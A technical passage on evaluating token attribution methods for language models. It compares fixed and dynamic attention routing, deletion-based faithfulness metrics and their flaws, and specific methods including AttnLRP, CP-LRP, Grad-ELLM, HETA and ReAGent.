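| Influence through generated words | direct only, with the prefix as written |
| What replaces a removed word | a vector of zeros |
| Kind of effect | the change when one word is removed alone |
| How coordinates become one score | not needed, since removal gives one number |

Most published heat maps include, at most, the information in the first row. If two methods differ in any row, they can disagree without either being wrong. If every row matches and both methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, a disagreement means that at least one is inaccurate, and running the model on the altered input can show which.

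## Whether a token's influence on attention counts

In the specification for the Dutch pronoun, the analyst removes "her" and every attention head recomputes its weights from the remaining words. The analyst could instead hold all attention weights at their original values and remove only the information "her" passes on. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, call the first option dynamic routing and the second fixed routing.

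A token supplies content and also helps set the attention weights. Fixed routing counts only the content, while dynamic routing counts both, so the same token can score positive under one and negative under the other.

### One head and three tokens

An invented example is small enough to solve exactly. One attention head reads three tokens with weights $a = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. Each value vector is reduced to a single number, the amount it would add to the target at full weight, and these numbers are $u = (0.1, 2, -1)$. The head's contribution to the target is

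$$f = \sum_i a_i u_i = 0.06 + 0.60 - 0.10 = 0.56$$

Raw attention ranks token 1 first. Under fixed routing, setting a token's value to zero lowers $f$ by $a_i u_i$. The drops for tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 0.06, 0.60 and −0.10, so this method ranks token 2 first.

If the analyst deletes token $i$ under dynamic routing, the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, which means dividing them by $1 - a_i$. The new output and the resulting drop are

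$$f_{-i} = \frac{f - a_i u_i}{1 - a_i}, \qquad f - f_{-i} = \frac{a_i (u_i - f)}{1 - a_i}$$

The drops are now −0.69, 0.62 and −0.17. Token 1 supplies almost nothing, yet deleting it changes the output the most because it was taking up 60% of the head's attention. Without it, tokens 2 and 3 have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output rises from 0.56 to 1.25. A heat map that showed only the size of each deletion effect would shade token 1 darkest, as would a map of raw attention.

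The numerator of the drop is a gradient. Let $c_i$ be the attention score of token $i$, the scaled comparison of query and key before the softmax. Raising $c_i$ increases the token's own weight at a rate of $a_i(1 - a_i)$ and decreases every other weight $a_j$ at a rate of $a_i a_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_i} = a_i u_i - a_i \sum_j a_j u_j = a_i (u_i - f)$$

This gives −0.28, 0.43 and −0.16. The sign depends on whether a token's value lies above or below the head's current output. Token 1's value of 0.1 is positive, but more attention to it would lower the output because 0.1 is less than the current output of 0.56.

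The gradient and the deletion drop always have the same sign, but the drop is larger in magnitude by a factor of $1/(1 - a_i)$. This factor is 1.1 for token 3, 2.5 for token 1, and 20 for an attention sink with a weight of 0.95, so a gradient badly understates the effect of deleting a sink.

The next table applies methods from each family to the same head. Gradient×input and AttnLRP also need the attention scores, which are 1.79, 1.10 and 0 here and produce the weights above. The example has no bias terms, and the table omits the query's own share, which is at most 0.02 in absolute value.

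| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | serve as the scores |
| Length of the weighted value | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.10 | fixed |
| ALTI share | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 | fixed |
| Zeroed value, or CP-LRP | 0.06 | 0.60 | −0.10 | fixed |
| Gradient×input | −0.43 | 1.07 | −0.10 | can change |
| AttnLRP | −0.09 | 0.42 | −0.05 | can change |
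| Deletion | −0.69 | 0.62 | −0.17 | can change |

Every method except raw attention ranks token 2 first. Token 1 gets a small positive score when the attention weights are fixed and a negative one when they can change.

Tokens like token 1 are common in real models. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a head can produce a small output only if it gives at least a minimum share of its attention to a token with a short value vector, called a sink. For example, if the sink has a value of 0 and all other tokens have a value of 2, the head must give the sink a weight of 0.95 to keep its output at 0.1. Fixed routing gives this sink a score of 0. Deletion gives it −1.9, because the head would output 2 without the sink.

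The formulas are exact only for one softmax with everything else unchanged. In a full model, deleting a token also changes the vectors at other positions, which changes the queries, keys and values that later layers compute. Other heads may cancel the effect or add to it. The example proves that the two conventions can disagree about the sign of a token's attribution, but not how often they do.

### The evidence from BERT

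You et al. tested whether CP-LRP or AttnLRP comes closer to leave-one-out scores. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP passes half of each head's relevance back through them.

They object to AttnLRP partly because it violates implementation invariance. Its scores for the factors of 2 × 3 × 4 depend on how the product is bracketed. Leave-one-out gives each factor a score of 24 under either bracketing, because setting any factor to zero makes the product zero. A method that always matched leave-one-out would therefore also be invariant.

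Invariance to the order of multiplication doesn't by itself make a method's scores match leave-one-out. In You and colleagues' handwritten-digit networks, AttnLRP's scores for the two orders correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both orders, but those scores correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out.

The main experiment used BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, with single sentences from SST and longer reviews from IMDB. You et al. masked one token at a time so that no position could attend to it, and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. BERT recomputed its attention among the remaining tokens, so these leave-one-out scores use dynamic routing.

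They also removed tokens cumulatively, from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, much as Achtibat and colleagues did on Llama 2. A larger gap between the two curves is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Curve gap, SST | Curve gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
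| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. On IMDB the two were practically tied. According to You and colleagues, this may be because longer texts contain more correlated words. They write that CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP on insertion and deletion metrics, but in this table that is true only for SST.

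Leave-one-out itself had a smaller curve gap than either LRP variant on both datasets. This can happen because the curves remove many tokens together, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each token alone. A high correlation with leave-one-out therefore shows agreement with one definition of importance, and a method with that correlation may not score well on another reasonable test.

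You and colleagues then combined the two rules, treating attention weights as constants in some layers and using AttnLRP in the others. On SST, the correlation was 0.55 when they treated the weights as constants in only the last six of BERT's 12 layers, and 0.29 when they did so in only the first six. They conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes most of its error in the middle and late layers.

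The IMDB correlations support this only for the middle layers. The best result there, 0.30, came from freezing the first seven, eight or nine layers, while freezing just the last two lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. (The curve gap on IMDB did improve when they froze the late layers.)

All these results come from classification with an encoder, not from text generation, and You and colleagues list generalisation to other architectures as an open question. They also acknowledge that masking tokens may produce out-of-distribution inputs.

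### How a correct idea can give worse scores

The SST result is puzzling because CP-LRP came closer to leave-one-out than AttnLRP did. Leave-one-out includes the effect of redirected attention, which AttnLRP is designed to account for and CP-LRP ignores. Either redirection matters little for most tokens in BERT, or AttnLRP estimates it so poorly that ignoring it gives a closer match.

You et al. suspect poor estimation, for two reasons. First, the softmax's built-in bias can spread relevance over tokens that supplied no evidence. Second, AttnLRP relies on the slope at the current attention scores. When those scores are large but similar, the slope can be a poor predictor of what would happen if a token were removed completely.

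Gradient×input and AttnLRP's softmax rule both multiply the slope at an attention score by the score itself. This product estimates the effect of moving the score to 0, whereas deleting the token moves it to minus infinity. Moving a positive score to 0 reduces the attention the token receives, as deletion does, but moving a negative score to 0 increases it.

Suppose the attention scores were −2.21, −2.90 and −4 instead of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The softmax depends only on the differences between them, so the weights, the output and the deletion drops all stay the same. But AttnLRP now gives the tokens 0.18, −0.01 and 0.11. Token 2 comes last, although deleting it still lowers the output by 0.62. CP-LRP's scores don't change. (The problem arises only when the shift comes from the tokens' own vectors. A bias added to every key would absorb its own share of the relevance.)

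The example doesn't show that AttnLRP fails on real models, where thousands of heads contribute. Evidence from decoder-only models has tended to favour counting a token's influence on attention. AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on Llama 2 in Achtibat and colleagues' tests. In Arras and colleagues' agreement test, it beat CP-LRP on Llama 3 but not on GPT-2. In Jantsch and colleagues' side experiment on Llama 3.1, an equal mix of value and query-key signals beat the value signals alone. None of these comparisons used single-token deletion as the reference, so they don't contradict the BERT result.

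### Arguments for the two conventions

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) gives the formal argument for fixing the weights. It shows that gradient×input doesn't conserve relevance through an attention head. The total relevance differs from the head's output by twice the attention-weighted covariance between the attention scores and the values. In the three-token example, the attribution scores sum to 0.52, including the query's share, while the head's output is 0.56.

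The error can be much larger in a head that attends strongly to tokens with unusually large values, and that head would then count for too much or too little in the final explanation. Holding the attention weights constant restores conservation. Ali and colleagues' rule beat their baselines on most of the tasks they tested, which included sentiment and emotion classification but not text generation.

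Fixed routing also describes the computation that took place. The head gave token 1 a weight of 0.6, and the output of 1.25 is hypothetical because it requires removing that token. Someone who wants to know where an answer's content came from has little use for how attention would have been redistributed. Fixed routing also keeps attention sinks from dominating the attribution map.

The drawback of fixed routing is that it gives tokens no credit for directing attention. Given the prompt "The blue box holds pens and the red box holds coins. The red box holds", a head could produce "coins" by using the second "red" to find the matching clause and then copying the object. CP-LRP gives queries no relevance, so the second "red" would get none from this step, even though changing it to "blue" would change the answer to "pens".

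Many of the tasks people give language models depend on this kind of selection. A question determines which sentence of a document the model uses, and an instruction can determine which parts of a conversation it ignores. Dynamic routing is the right convention for anyone who plans to edit a prompt, because redirected attention is part of the edit's effect.

Dynamic routing is also ambiguous, because how much attention shifts to the other tokens depends on how the analyst removes a token. If the analyst keeps token 1 in place but sets its vector to zeros, its attention score becomes 0 instead of disappearing. With the original scores, the weights become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the output rises to 1.0. The drop is −0.44, compared with −0.69 for deletion.

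The convention can also change which attribution method scores best. On one of Huang and Chan's metrics, their own method, Grad-ELLM, ranked first for both Llama and Mistral under dynamic routing, but for only one of them under fixed routing.

### What agreement between methods reveals

Checking which methods agree does not settle such questions. In the three-token example, the fixed-routing and deletion scores are both exact, but their rank correlation is only 0.5. The correlation becomes −0.5 if a heat map discards the signs.

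This is why Sarpong and Commey treat disagreement between two methods as informative only when both use the same target, baseline, path and way of perturbing the input. Plain gradients and KernelSHAP, their example, calculate different quantities, so their results need not agree.

Agreement between attribution methods can be as uninformative as disagreement. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) compared explanations of text classifiers, including DistilBERT, and found that attention-based scores generally correlated weakly with scores from other attribution methods. Two pairs of methods agreed moderately well on DistilBERT, but in each pair one method's software was based on the other's.

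Studies also differ on which family of methods shows the most internal agreement. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found the most agreement between the two perturbation methods, LIME and PartitionSHAP, whereas Krishna and colleagues had found more agreement among gradient-based methods.

Choosing how to measure agreement is part of the difficulty. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) warns that Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares every pair of tokens, can mislead because the order of unimportant tokens is mostly noise. In a text of 100 tokens, 4,465 of the 4,950 pairs include none of the top five tokens, so two methods could agree perfectly on the top five and still have a correlation near zero. Measures that use only the top tokens avoid this problem, but they miss disagreements about tokens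 with negative scores, such as token 1.

These results all come from classifiers. A more recent classifier study, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), found rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 among integrated gradients, a second gradient method and SHAP. However, it scored 116 internal features of a sentiment classifier rather than the tokens of a prompt.

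Liu and colleagues' AttriBoT experiments used leave-one-out scores from smaller Llama models to identify the 70-billion-parameter model's highest-scoring passages. These scores did so more reliably than many baselines that used far more computation.

This fits the idea that methods agree when they measure the same thing, even across different models. But Liu and colleagues removed whole sentences or paragraphs, and the model recomputed its attention each time. Their leave-one-out scores therefore combine the effects of lost content and redirected attention, and the comparison can't separate the two.

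### An experiment for decoder-only models

An experiment could separate them by measuring each token's effect twice on the same generated text. For the dynamic measurement, the researcher masks a prompt token in every layer and lets the model recompute its attention, as You and colleagues did with BERT. For the fixed measurement, the researcher sets the attention to that token to zero in every layer and keeps all other attention weights at their original values. Subtracting the fixed drop from the dynamic drop gives the effect of redirected attention. In the three-token example, this effect is −0.75 for token 1, 0.02 for token 2 and −0.07 for token 3.

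CP-LRP and AttnLRP would then score the same target, such as the logit of the generated token minus the logit of a named alternative. CP-LRP's scores should predict the fixed drops. If AttnLRP's softmax rule works, AttnLRP's scores should predict the dynamic drops better than CP-LRP's do, and the difference between the two sets of scores should track the measured effect of redirected attention. The last comparison is the most direct test of the rule, because scores can correlate well with the effects of deletion even if they capture only the content that tokens contribute.

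The analysis should treat the first token separately, since a single strong attention sink could determine the whole correlation. It should also cover several kinds of text, because copying a name from a document probably depends on selection more than continuing a common phrase does. Removing groups of tokens as well as single ones would show whether redundancy hides some of the effects. The computation is manageable, since the single-token measurements take about 1,000 model runs for a 500-token prompt and a 100-token answer.

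If AttnLRP predicted the dynamic drops best and CP-LRP the fixed drops, each method would approximate a different quantity well, and the choice between them would depend on the user's question. If CP-LRP predicted both best, AttnLRP's softmax rule would fail at the task that justifies it, and the BERT result would extend to text generators. If the redirected-attention effects were tiny for nearly every token except the sinks, the choice of convention would matter far less than the three-token example suggests.

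## What deletion tests reward

Few researchers have compared attribution scores with the measured effect of every token. Most published rankings of attribution methods come from a quicker test, in which researchers remove each method's highest-scoring tokens and measure how much the model's output changes.

The two standard measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trace to work by DeYoung and colleagues in 2020. If $f(x)$ is the target on the full input and $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, then

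$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T_k)$$

As in the tests of ALTI, a good method has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Suppose a model predicts "Tokyo" with probability 0.80, and a method ranks four input words in the order "Japan", "capital", "flight", "the". The invented probabilities below show how the model's probability for "Tokyo" changes as words are deleted.

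| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring first | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Lowest-scoring first | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

For the top two words, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. Removing the two lowest-scoring words leaves the top two, so sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.

Each row of the table is a deletion curve. The gap between the two curves averages 0.50 over the three middle columns. Achtibat and colleagues used the same measure to test AttnLRP. Reading the lower row from right to left gives an insertion curve, which starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring words first.

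If the method had ranked "capital" above "Japan", both measures would be the same for the top two words, but the deletion curve would change. None of these tests depends on the size of the scores, so a method that gives "Japan" 97% of the credit gets the same result as one that gives it 28% if both rank the words in the same order.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give opposite results when evidence is redundant. If either of two sentences is enough for the model to answer, every ranking of the two has the worst comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency at $k = 1$. If the model needs both sentences, the results are reversed.

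### The charge of circularity

One objection to deletion tests is that they favour methods that also work by deletion, and penalise gradients and relevance propagation for estimating something else. This objection already applied to the ContextCite and AttriCoT results.

Huang and Chan come close to this complaint in a 2026 paper first titled *Grad-ELLM*. They reason that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound for deletion tests that measure changes in probability, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing features. That claim is too strong, because Value Zeroing, as Mohebbi and colleagues defined it, compares vectors inside the model rather than predictions. Even leave-one-out had a smaller gap between its deletion curves on BERT than either version of relevance propagation.

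Huang and Chan's deletion results also show that altering the input doesn't guarantee success. They removed 5% of the tokens at a time from classification prompts and measured how often the predicted label changed. The numbers are areas under the curve, averaged over three datasets, and higher is better.

| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.302 |
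| Gradient×input | 0.265 | 0.260 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.252 |
| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.233 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.238 |

ReAGent, which replaces tokens with RoBERTa's guesses, did about as well as random scores. (Huang and Chan ran it with reduced settings, so this was not a full test of the method.)

A better reply to the charge is that it is fair for a method that measures the effect of deletion to win when the user wants to know that effect. Researchers can also test the method's scores on deletions it did not use, as they do with the linear datamodeling score.

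Deletion tests can mislead someone who wants to explain how the model processed the intact text. If deleting a comma disrupts the model's output even though the model barely used the comma, leave-one-out wrongly gives the comma a high score. A deletion test then confirms that score because it measures the same disruption. A gradient method that correctly gave the comma a low score would do worse on the test.

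### Soft deletion and ReAGent's scores

Zhao and Aletras (2023) designed softer versions of the two measures for classifiers, and Zhao and Shan adapted them to text generation when they introduced ReAGent. These versions evaluate the size of the scores as well as their order, and damage tokens to varying degrees instead of removing them.

The soft test treats each score $s_i$ as a probability. To test sufficiency, it keeps each coordinate of token $i$'s vector with probability $s_i$ and sets the others to zero. To test comprehensiveness, it sets each coordinate to zero with probability $s_i$. A token with a score of 0.9 therefore keeps about 90% of its coordinates in the sufficiency test and about 10% in the comprehensiveness test.

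Zhao and Shan found that the probability of one specific token was too sensitive for this purpose, because almost any damage sent it close to zero. They measured the change in the whole prediction with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_w \left(\sqrt{p_w} - \sqrt{q_w}\right)^2}$$

Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ be the distances from the original prediction after keeping or removing coordinates according to the scores, and let $\Delta_0$ be the distance after setting the whole input to zero. The normalised measures are

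$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both. If the three distances are 0.15, 0.48 and 0.60, Soft-NS is 0.75 and Soft-NC is 0.80.

Soft deletion probably does not avoid out-of-distribution inputs, although its supporters argue that it does. A vector with half its coordinates set to zero corresponds to no word, and neither do Noiser's blurred vectors.

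ReAGent's published scores come from six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, all now several generations old. The TellMeWhy dataset contains questions about why characters in short stories did something, and the other two datasets were later used for Noiser. Each number is the logarithm of the ratio of a result to the result for random scores, so 0 means no better than random. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between the input and a set of baselines.

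| Method | LongRA, Soft-NC | TellMeWhy, Soft-NC | WikiBio, Soft-NC | LongRA, Soft-NS | TellMeWhy, Soft-NS | WikiBio, Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −0.28 | 2.16 | 1.18 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attention rollout | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.21 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Gradient×input | 1.42 | 1.46 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.11 | −0.12 | −0.03 | 0.51 |
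| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.91 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| ReAGent | 5.40 | 4.50 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

ReAGent came first in every column, usually by a wide margin, but the scores are noisy. When Zhao and Shan varied ReAGent's settings on one small model, its Soft-NC ranged from 1.48 to 4.01, and two rows that list identical settings have values of 2.17 and 1.48.

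The ReAGent paper also tests a version that replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, which produces gibberish. This version had a higher Soft-NC than the RoBERTa version on all six models (6.9 against 2.7 on GPT-J, for example). Natural replacements, the main argument for ReAGent, greatly reduced the number of steps but lowered the comprehensiveness score.

### How much text each method keeps

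A more basic flaw of the soft measures is that a heat map with no information in it can score extremely well on both. Suppose a method gives every token a score of 1. The sufficiency test then keeps the whole input, so the prediction doesn't change and Soft-NS is 1, its maximum. The comprehensiveness test removes everything, so Soft-NC is also 1.

Huang and Chan found a milder form of this problem in practice. They ran the original measures on IMDb film reviews with a Llama model and calculated the average number of words that each method's scores would keep. DeepLIFT explains a prediction by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Gradient×activation applies the gradient×input formula to vectors inside the model.

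| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient×input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Gradient×activation | 19 | 0.091 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

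Random scores ranked second on sufficiency, ahead of seven real attribution methods, because they kept ten times as many words as Value Zeroing and about four times as many as the gradient methods. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, kept almost as many words as random scores and ranked just above them. A method could improve its rank on this measure just by multiplying all its scores by a constant.

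Their correction, π-Soft, raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02 average 0.14. To reach a target of 0.5, $\alpha$ must be about 0.3, which turns the scores into 0.70, 0.50 and 0.31. The order stays the same, and every method now keeps half the text on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

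The correction can't change a score of exactly zero, whatever the power, so a map with zeros for 40% of the tokens can't reach a target above 0.6. It also changes the ratios between scores, so the test no longer evaluates the score sizes that the method produced.

The first version of the paper reports these averages over five datasets, three of classification and two of text generation.

| Method | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NS | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Mistral, π-Soft-NC |
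|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.278 | 0.307 | 0.430 | 0.354 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.339 | 0.335 | 0.906 | 0.399 |
| Gradient×input | 0.329 | 0.334 | 0.974 | 0.401 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.310 | 0.872 | 0.373 |
| Gradient×activation | 0.328 | 0.334 | 0.793 | 0.399 |
| Plain gradient | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.756 | 0.405 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.221 | 0.237 | 0.706 | 0.249 |
| Random scores | 0.379 | 0.333 | 1.078 | 0.548 |
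| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 0.383 | 1.115 | 0.491 |

Grad-ELLM had the best average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, but no method led on every dataset. For example, DeepLIFT led on TellMeWhy with Llama, and plain gradients led on short film reviews with Mistral.

Random scores remain a problem even though every method now keeps the same amount of text. On Llama, they beat all seven established methods on both measures. On Mistral, they beat every method, including Grad-ELLM, on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral's attention design makes the model depend on many tokens, so damaging tokens at random is especially disruptive.

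Comprehensiveness measures how much a prediction's probability falls when the highest-scored tokens are deleted, whatever causes the fall. Random scores may do well because they spread the deletions over the whole prompt, including the instructions, which may disturb the prediction more than deleting a compact group of relevant words.

Llama's average comprehensiveness scores also depend heavily on a few extreme values. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, most methods scored well above 1, meaning that partial deletion changed the prediction more than setting the entire input to zero did. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing would move from second-to-last place to first because of its equally extreme score of 2.40 on WikiBio.

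### Grad-ELLM and its two sets of claims

Grad-ELLM combines gradients with the value vectors that attention heads pass on. In each layer, it takes the gradient of the target logit with respect to the attention block's output. This gives a weight $w_c$ for each coordinate $c$. The score of token $i$ in that layer is

$$H_i = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Bigr)$$

where $v_{ic}$ is a coordinate of the token's value vector and $\lambda_i$ describes how well its key matches the current query. Grad-ELLM adds up the results from several layers. Tokens that lower the logit get a score of zero.

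If $\lambda_i$ were the attention weight, this would be a natural estimate of how much each token's content raised the logit. Grad-ELLM instead rescales the query-key comparisons to run from 0 to 1. For example, comparisons of 2, 1 and 0 give attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but rescaled values of 1, 0.5 and 0. Huang and Chan want this step to reveal tokens that resemble the attended one and probably contain similar information. It also gives credit to tokens that received little attention, which explains why Grad-ELLM's scores keep so many words.

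With the original attention weights, Grad-ELLM's deletion result on Llama rose from 0.269 to 0.284, close to Value Zeroing's. On Mistral, the choice of weights made almost no difference. Grad-ELLM was also faster, taking 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama, compared with 6.5 seconds for integrated gradients and 45 for Value Zeroing.

The first version of the paper claims that Grad-ELLM is consistently more faithful than other methods, but its Mistral comprehensiveness result contradicts this. The later version makes weaker claims and has a new title that puts the evaluation first. It adds tests on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where plain attention had the best average sufficiency (0.619) and Grad-ELLM came fifth of seven methods (0.593). Grad-ELLM had the best comprehensiveness, but only narrowly (0.420, against 0.416 for attention). Random scores came last on sufficiency, but their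 comprehensiveness (0.377) was better than that of DeepLIFT, gradient×input and integrated gradients.

Huang and Chan conclude from their results on the larger model that researchers should evaluate faithfulness along several dimensions, because sparse maps tend to do better on sufficiency and dense maps on comprehensiveness. This conclusion is better supported than the original one.

Even the later version's narrow lead of 0.004 is probably inflated. Huang and Chan tried Grad-ELLM with 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and, for each dataset and model, kept the number that scored best on the same π-Soft measures they used to compare methods. Selecting the number of layers this way tends to raise the score, and the lead could easily disappear without it.

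### HETA and second-order effects

HETA is another 2026 method for decoder-only models. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report that it ranks first on Soft-NS and Soft-NC for every model and task, and describe ReAGent as consistently second. They used the original measures, without Huang and Chan's correction.

Their motivation is that gradients can be zero even when an input matters. For example, $f(x) = 1 - x^2$ has a slope of zero at $x = 0$, but moving $x$ to 1 lowers $f$ from 1 to 0. The second derivative, −2, shows that $x$ matters. For a function of many inputs, the table of all second derivatives is called the Hessian.

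HETA scores token $i$ by combining three quantities:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

- $M_i$ is a variant of attention rollout that also takes into account the length of the value vectors. These numbers sum to 1 over the input.
- $S_i$ estimates the size of the second derivatives for token $i$'s vector. The software multiplies the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s, which avoids having to build the whole table.
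- $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without token $i$.

In the main experiments, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5. If a token has $M = 0.4$, $S = 0.2$ and $I = 1$, its score is 0.4 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.24.

The second-order term does less than Pramanik and colleagues suggest, because local curvature can't fix the kind of saturation they use to illustrate the failure of gradients. Their example is the function $\log(1 + e^z)$ at very negative $z$. At $z = -10$, the slope and the second derivative are both about 0.000045, so neither predicts that raising $z$ to 0 would lift the function from almost 0 to 0.69.

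$S_i$ also uses only the part of the Hessian that involves token $i$ alone. For $f = x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are different tokens, the second derivative with respect to each token is zero, so $S$ is zero for both. The interaction appears only in the mixed derivative, which the formula omits. HETA could still detect the interaction through $I_i$, but that term is computed by ordinary masking, which gives HETA the same advantage on deletion tests as other perturbation methods.

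The margins in the results are remarkably large. On LongRA with GPT-J, HETA has a Soft-NC of 10.3, while ReAGent has 1.68. ReAGent ranks fourth there, also behind integrated gradients and a method by Phukan and colleagues that matches vectors inside the model.

There are strong reasons not to rely on this comparison. Five of the GPT-J rows match rows in Zhao and Shan's table above, four of them under the name of a different method:

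| Row in the HETA results for GPT-J | Matching row in Zhao and Shan's averages |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
| ContextCite | Gradient×input |
| TDD-backward | Gradient SHAP |
| Attention rollout | LIME |
| fAML | Attention rollout |

All 30 numbers agree to within rounding, although Zhao and Shan's figures are averages over six models. Whatever the cause, these rows can't serve as measurements of the named methods on GPT-J. The ranking therefore lacks reliable results for the competing methods.

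The size of HETA's own scores is also hard to explain. The original measures can't be negative, but the HETA results include negative numbers, so the reported values are presumably logarithms relative to random scores, like Zhao and Shan's. If these are natural logarithms, 10.3 means that HETA changed the prediction about 30,000 times as much as random scores did. The Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so random scores would have changed the prediction by less than 0.00004, which is plausible only if they removed almost nothing from the text.

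π-Soft corrects this imbalance, so it would probably shrink HETA's lead. It is unclear whether HETA would still rank first, because the results don't include retained-word counts. Finding out would require rerunning all the methods with equal amounts of text.

Pramanik and colleagues support their ranking with a second test, in which they joined an irrelevant story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. The score is the share of attribution on important tokens in the science passage minus the share on important tokens in the story. Under this definition, HETA can't score above 1, because its attributions are never negative and the shares add up to 1. However, the paper reports scores between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA.

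### Edits that keep the text natural

Instead of deleting tokens, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measure how many of an attribution method's top-scoring tokens another model has to rewrite before the prediction changes. The method that needs the fewest rewritten tokens counts as the most faithful.

They first trained two Pythia models and GPT-J as editors that fill in blanks. Each training example contained a text with 5% to 50% of its tokens blanked out, the correct label and the complete text. An editor could then take "a clear [blank] of purpose" with the label "negative" and write "a clear lack of purpose".

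The test itself has three steps:

1. Gemma-2b classifies a text, and an attribution method scores the tokens by asking why the model chose this label over the runner-up.
2. The editor rewrites the top 10% of tokens to fit the runner-up label.
3. If Gemma's prediction doesn't change, the editor rewrites the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. Texts that never change count as 50%.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh checked whether the edited texts were natural by measuring the probability Gemma assigned to them. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. The table shows the percentage of out-of-distribution texts among edited short film reviews from SST-2, with the tokens to edit chosen by gradient norm.

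| Treatment of the top-scoring tokens | Gemma trained on the task | Off-the-shelf Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by Pythia 1.4B | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Rewrite by Pythia 2.8B | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Rewrite by GPT-J | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Deletion | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| Replacement with an "unknown" symbol | 0.6 | 97.5 |
| Replacement with a mask symbol | 0.0 | 94.8 |
| Blocking attention to the tokens | 0.1 | 80.9 |

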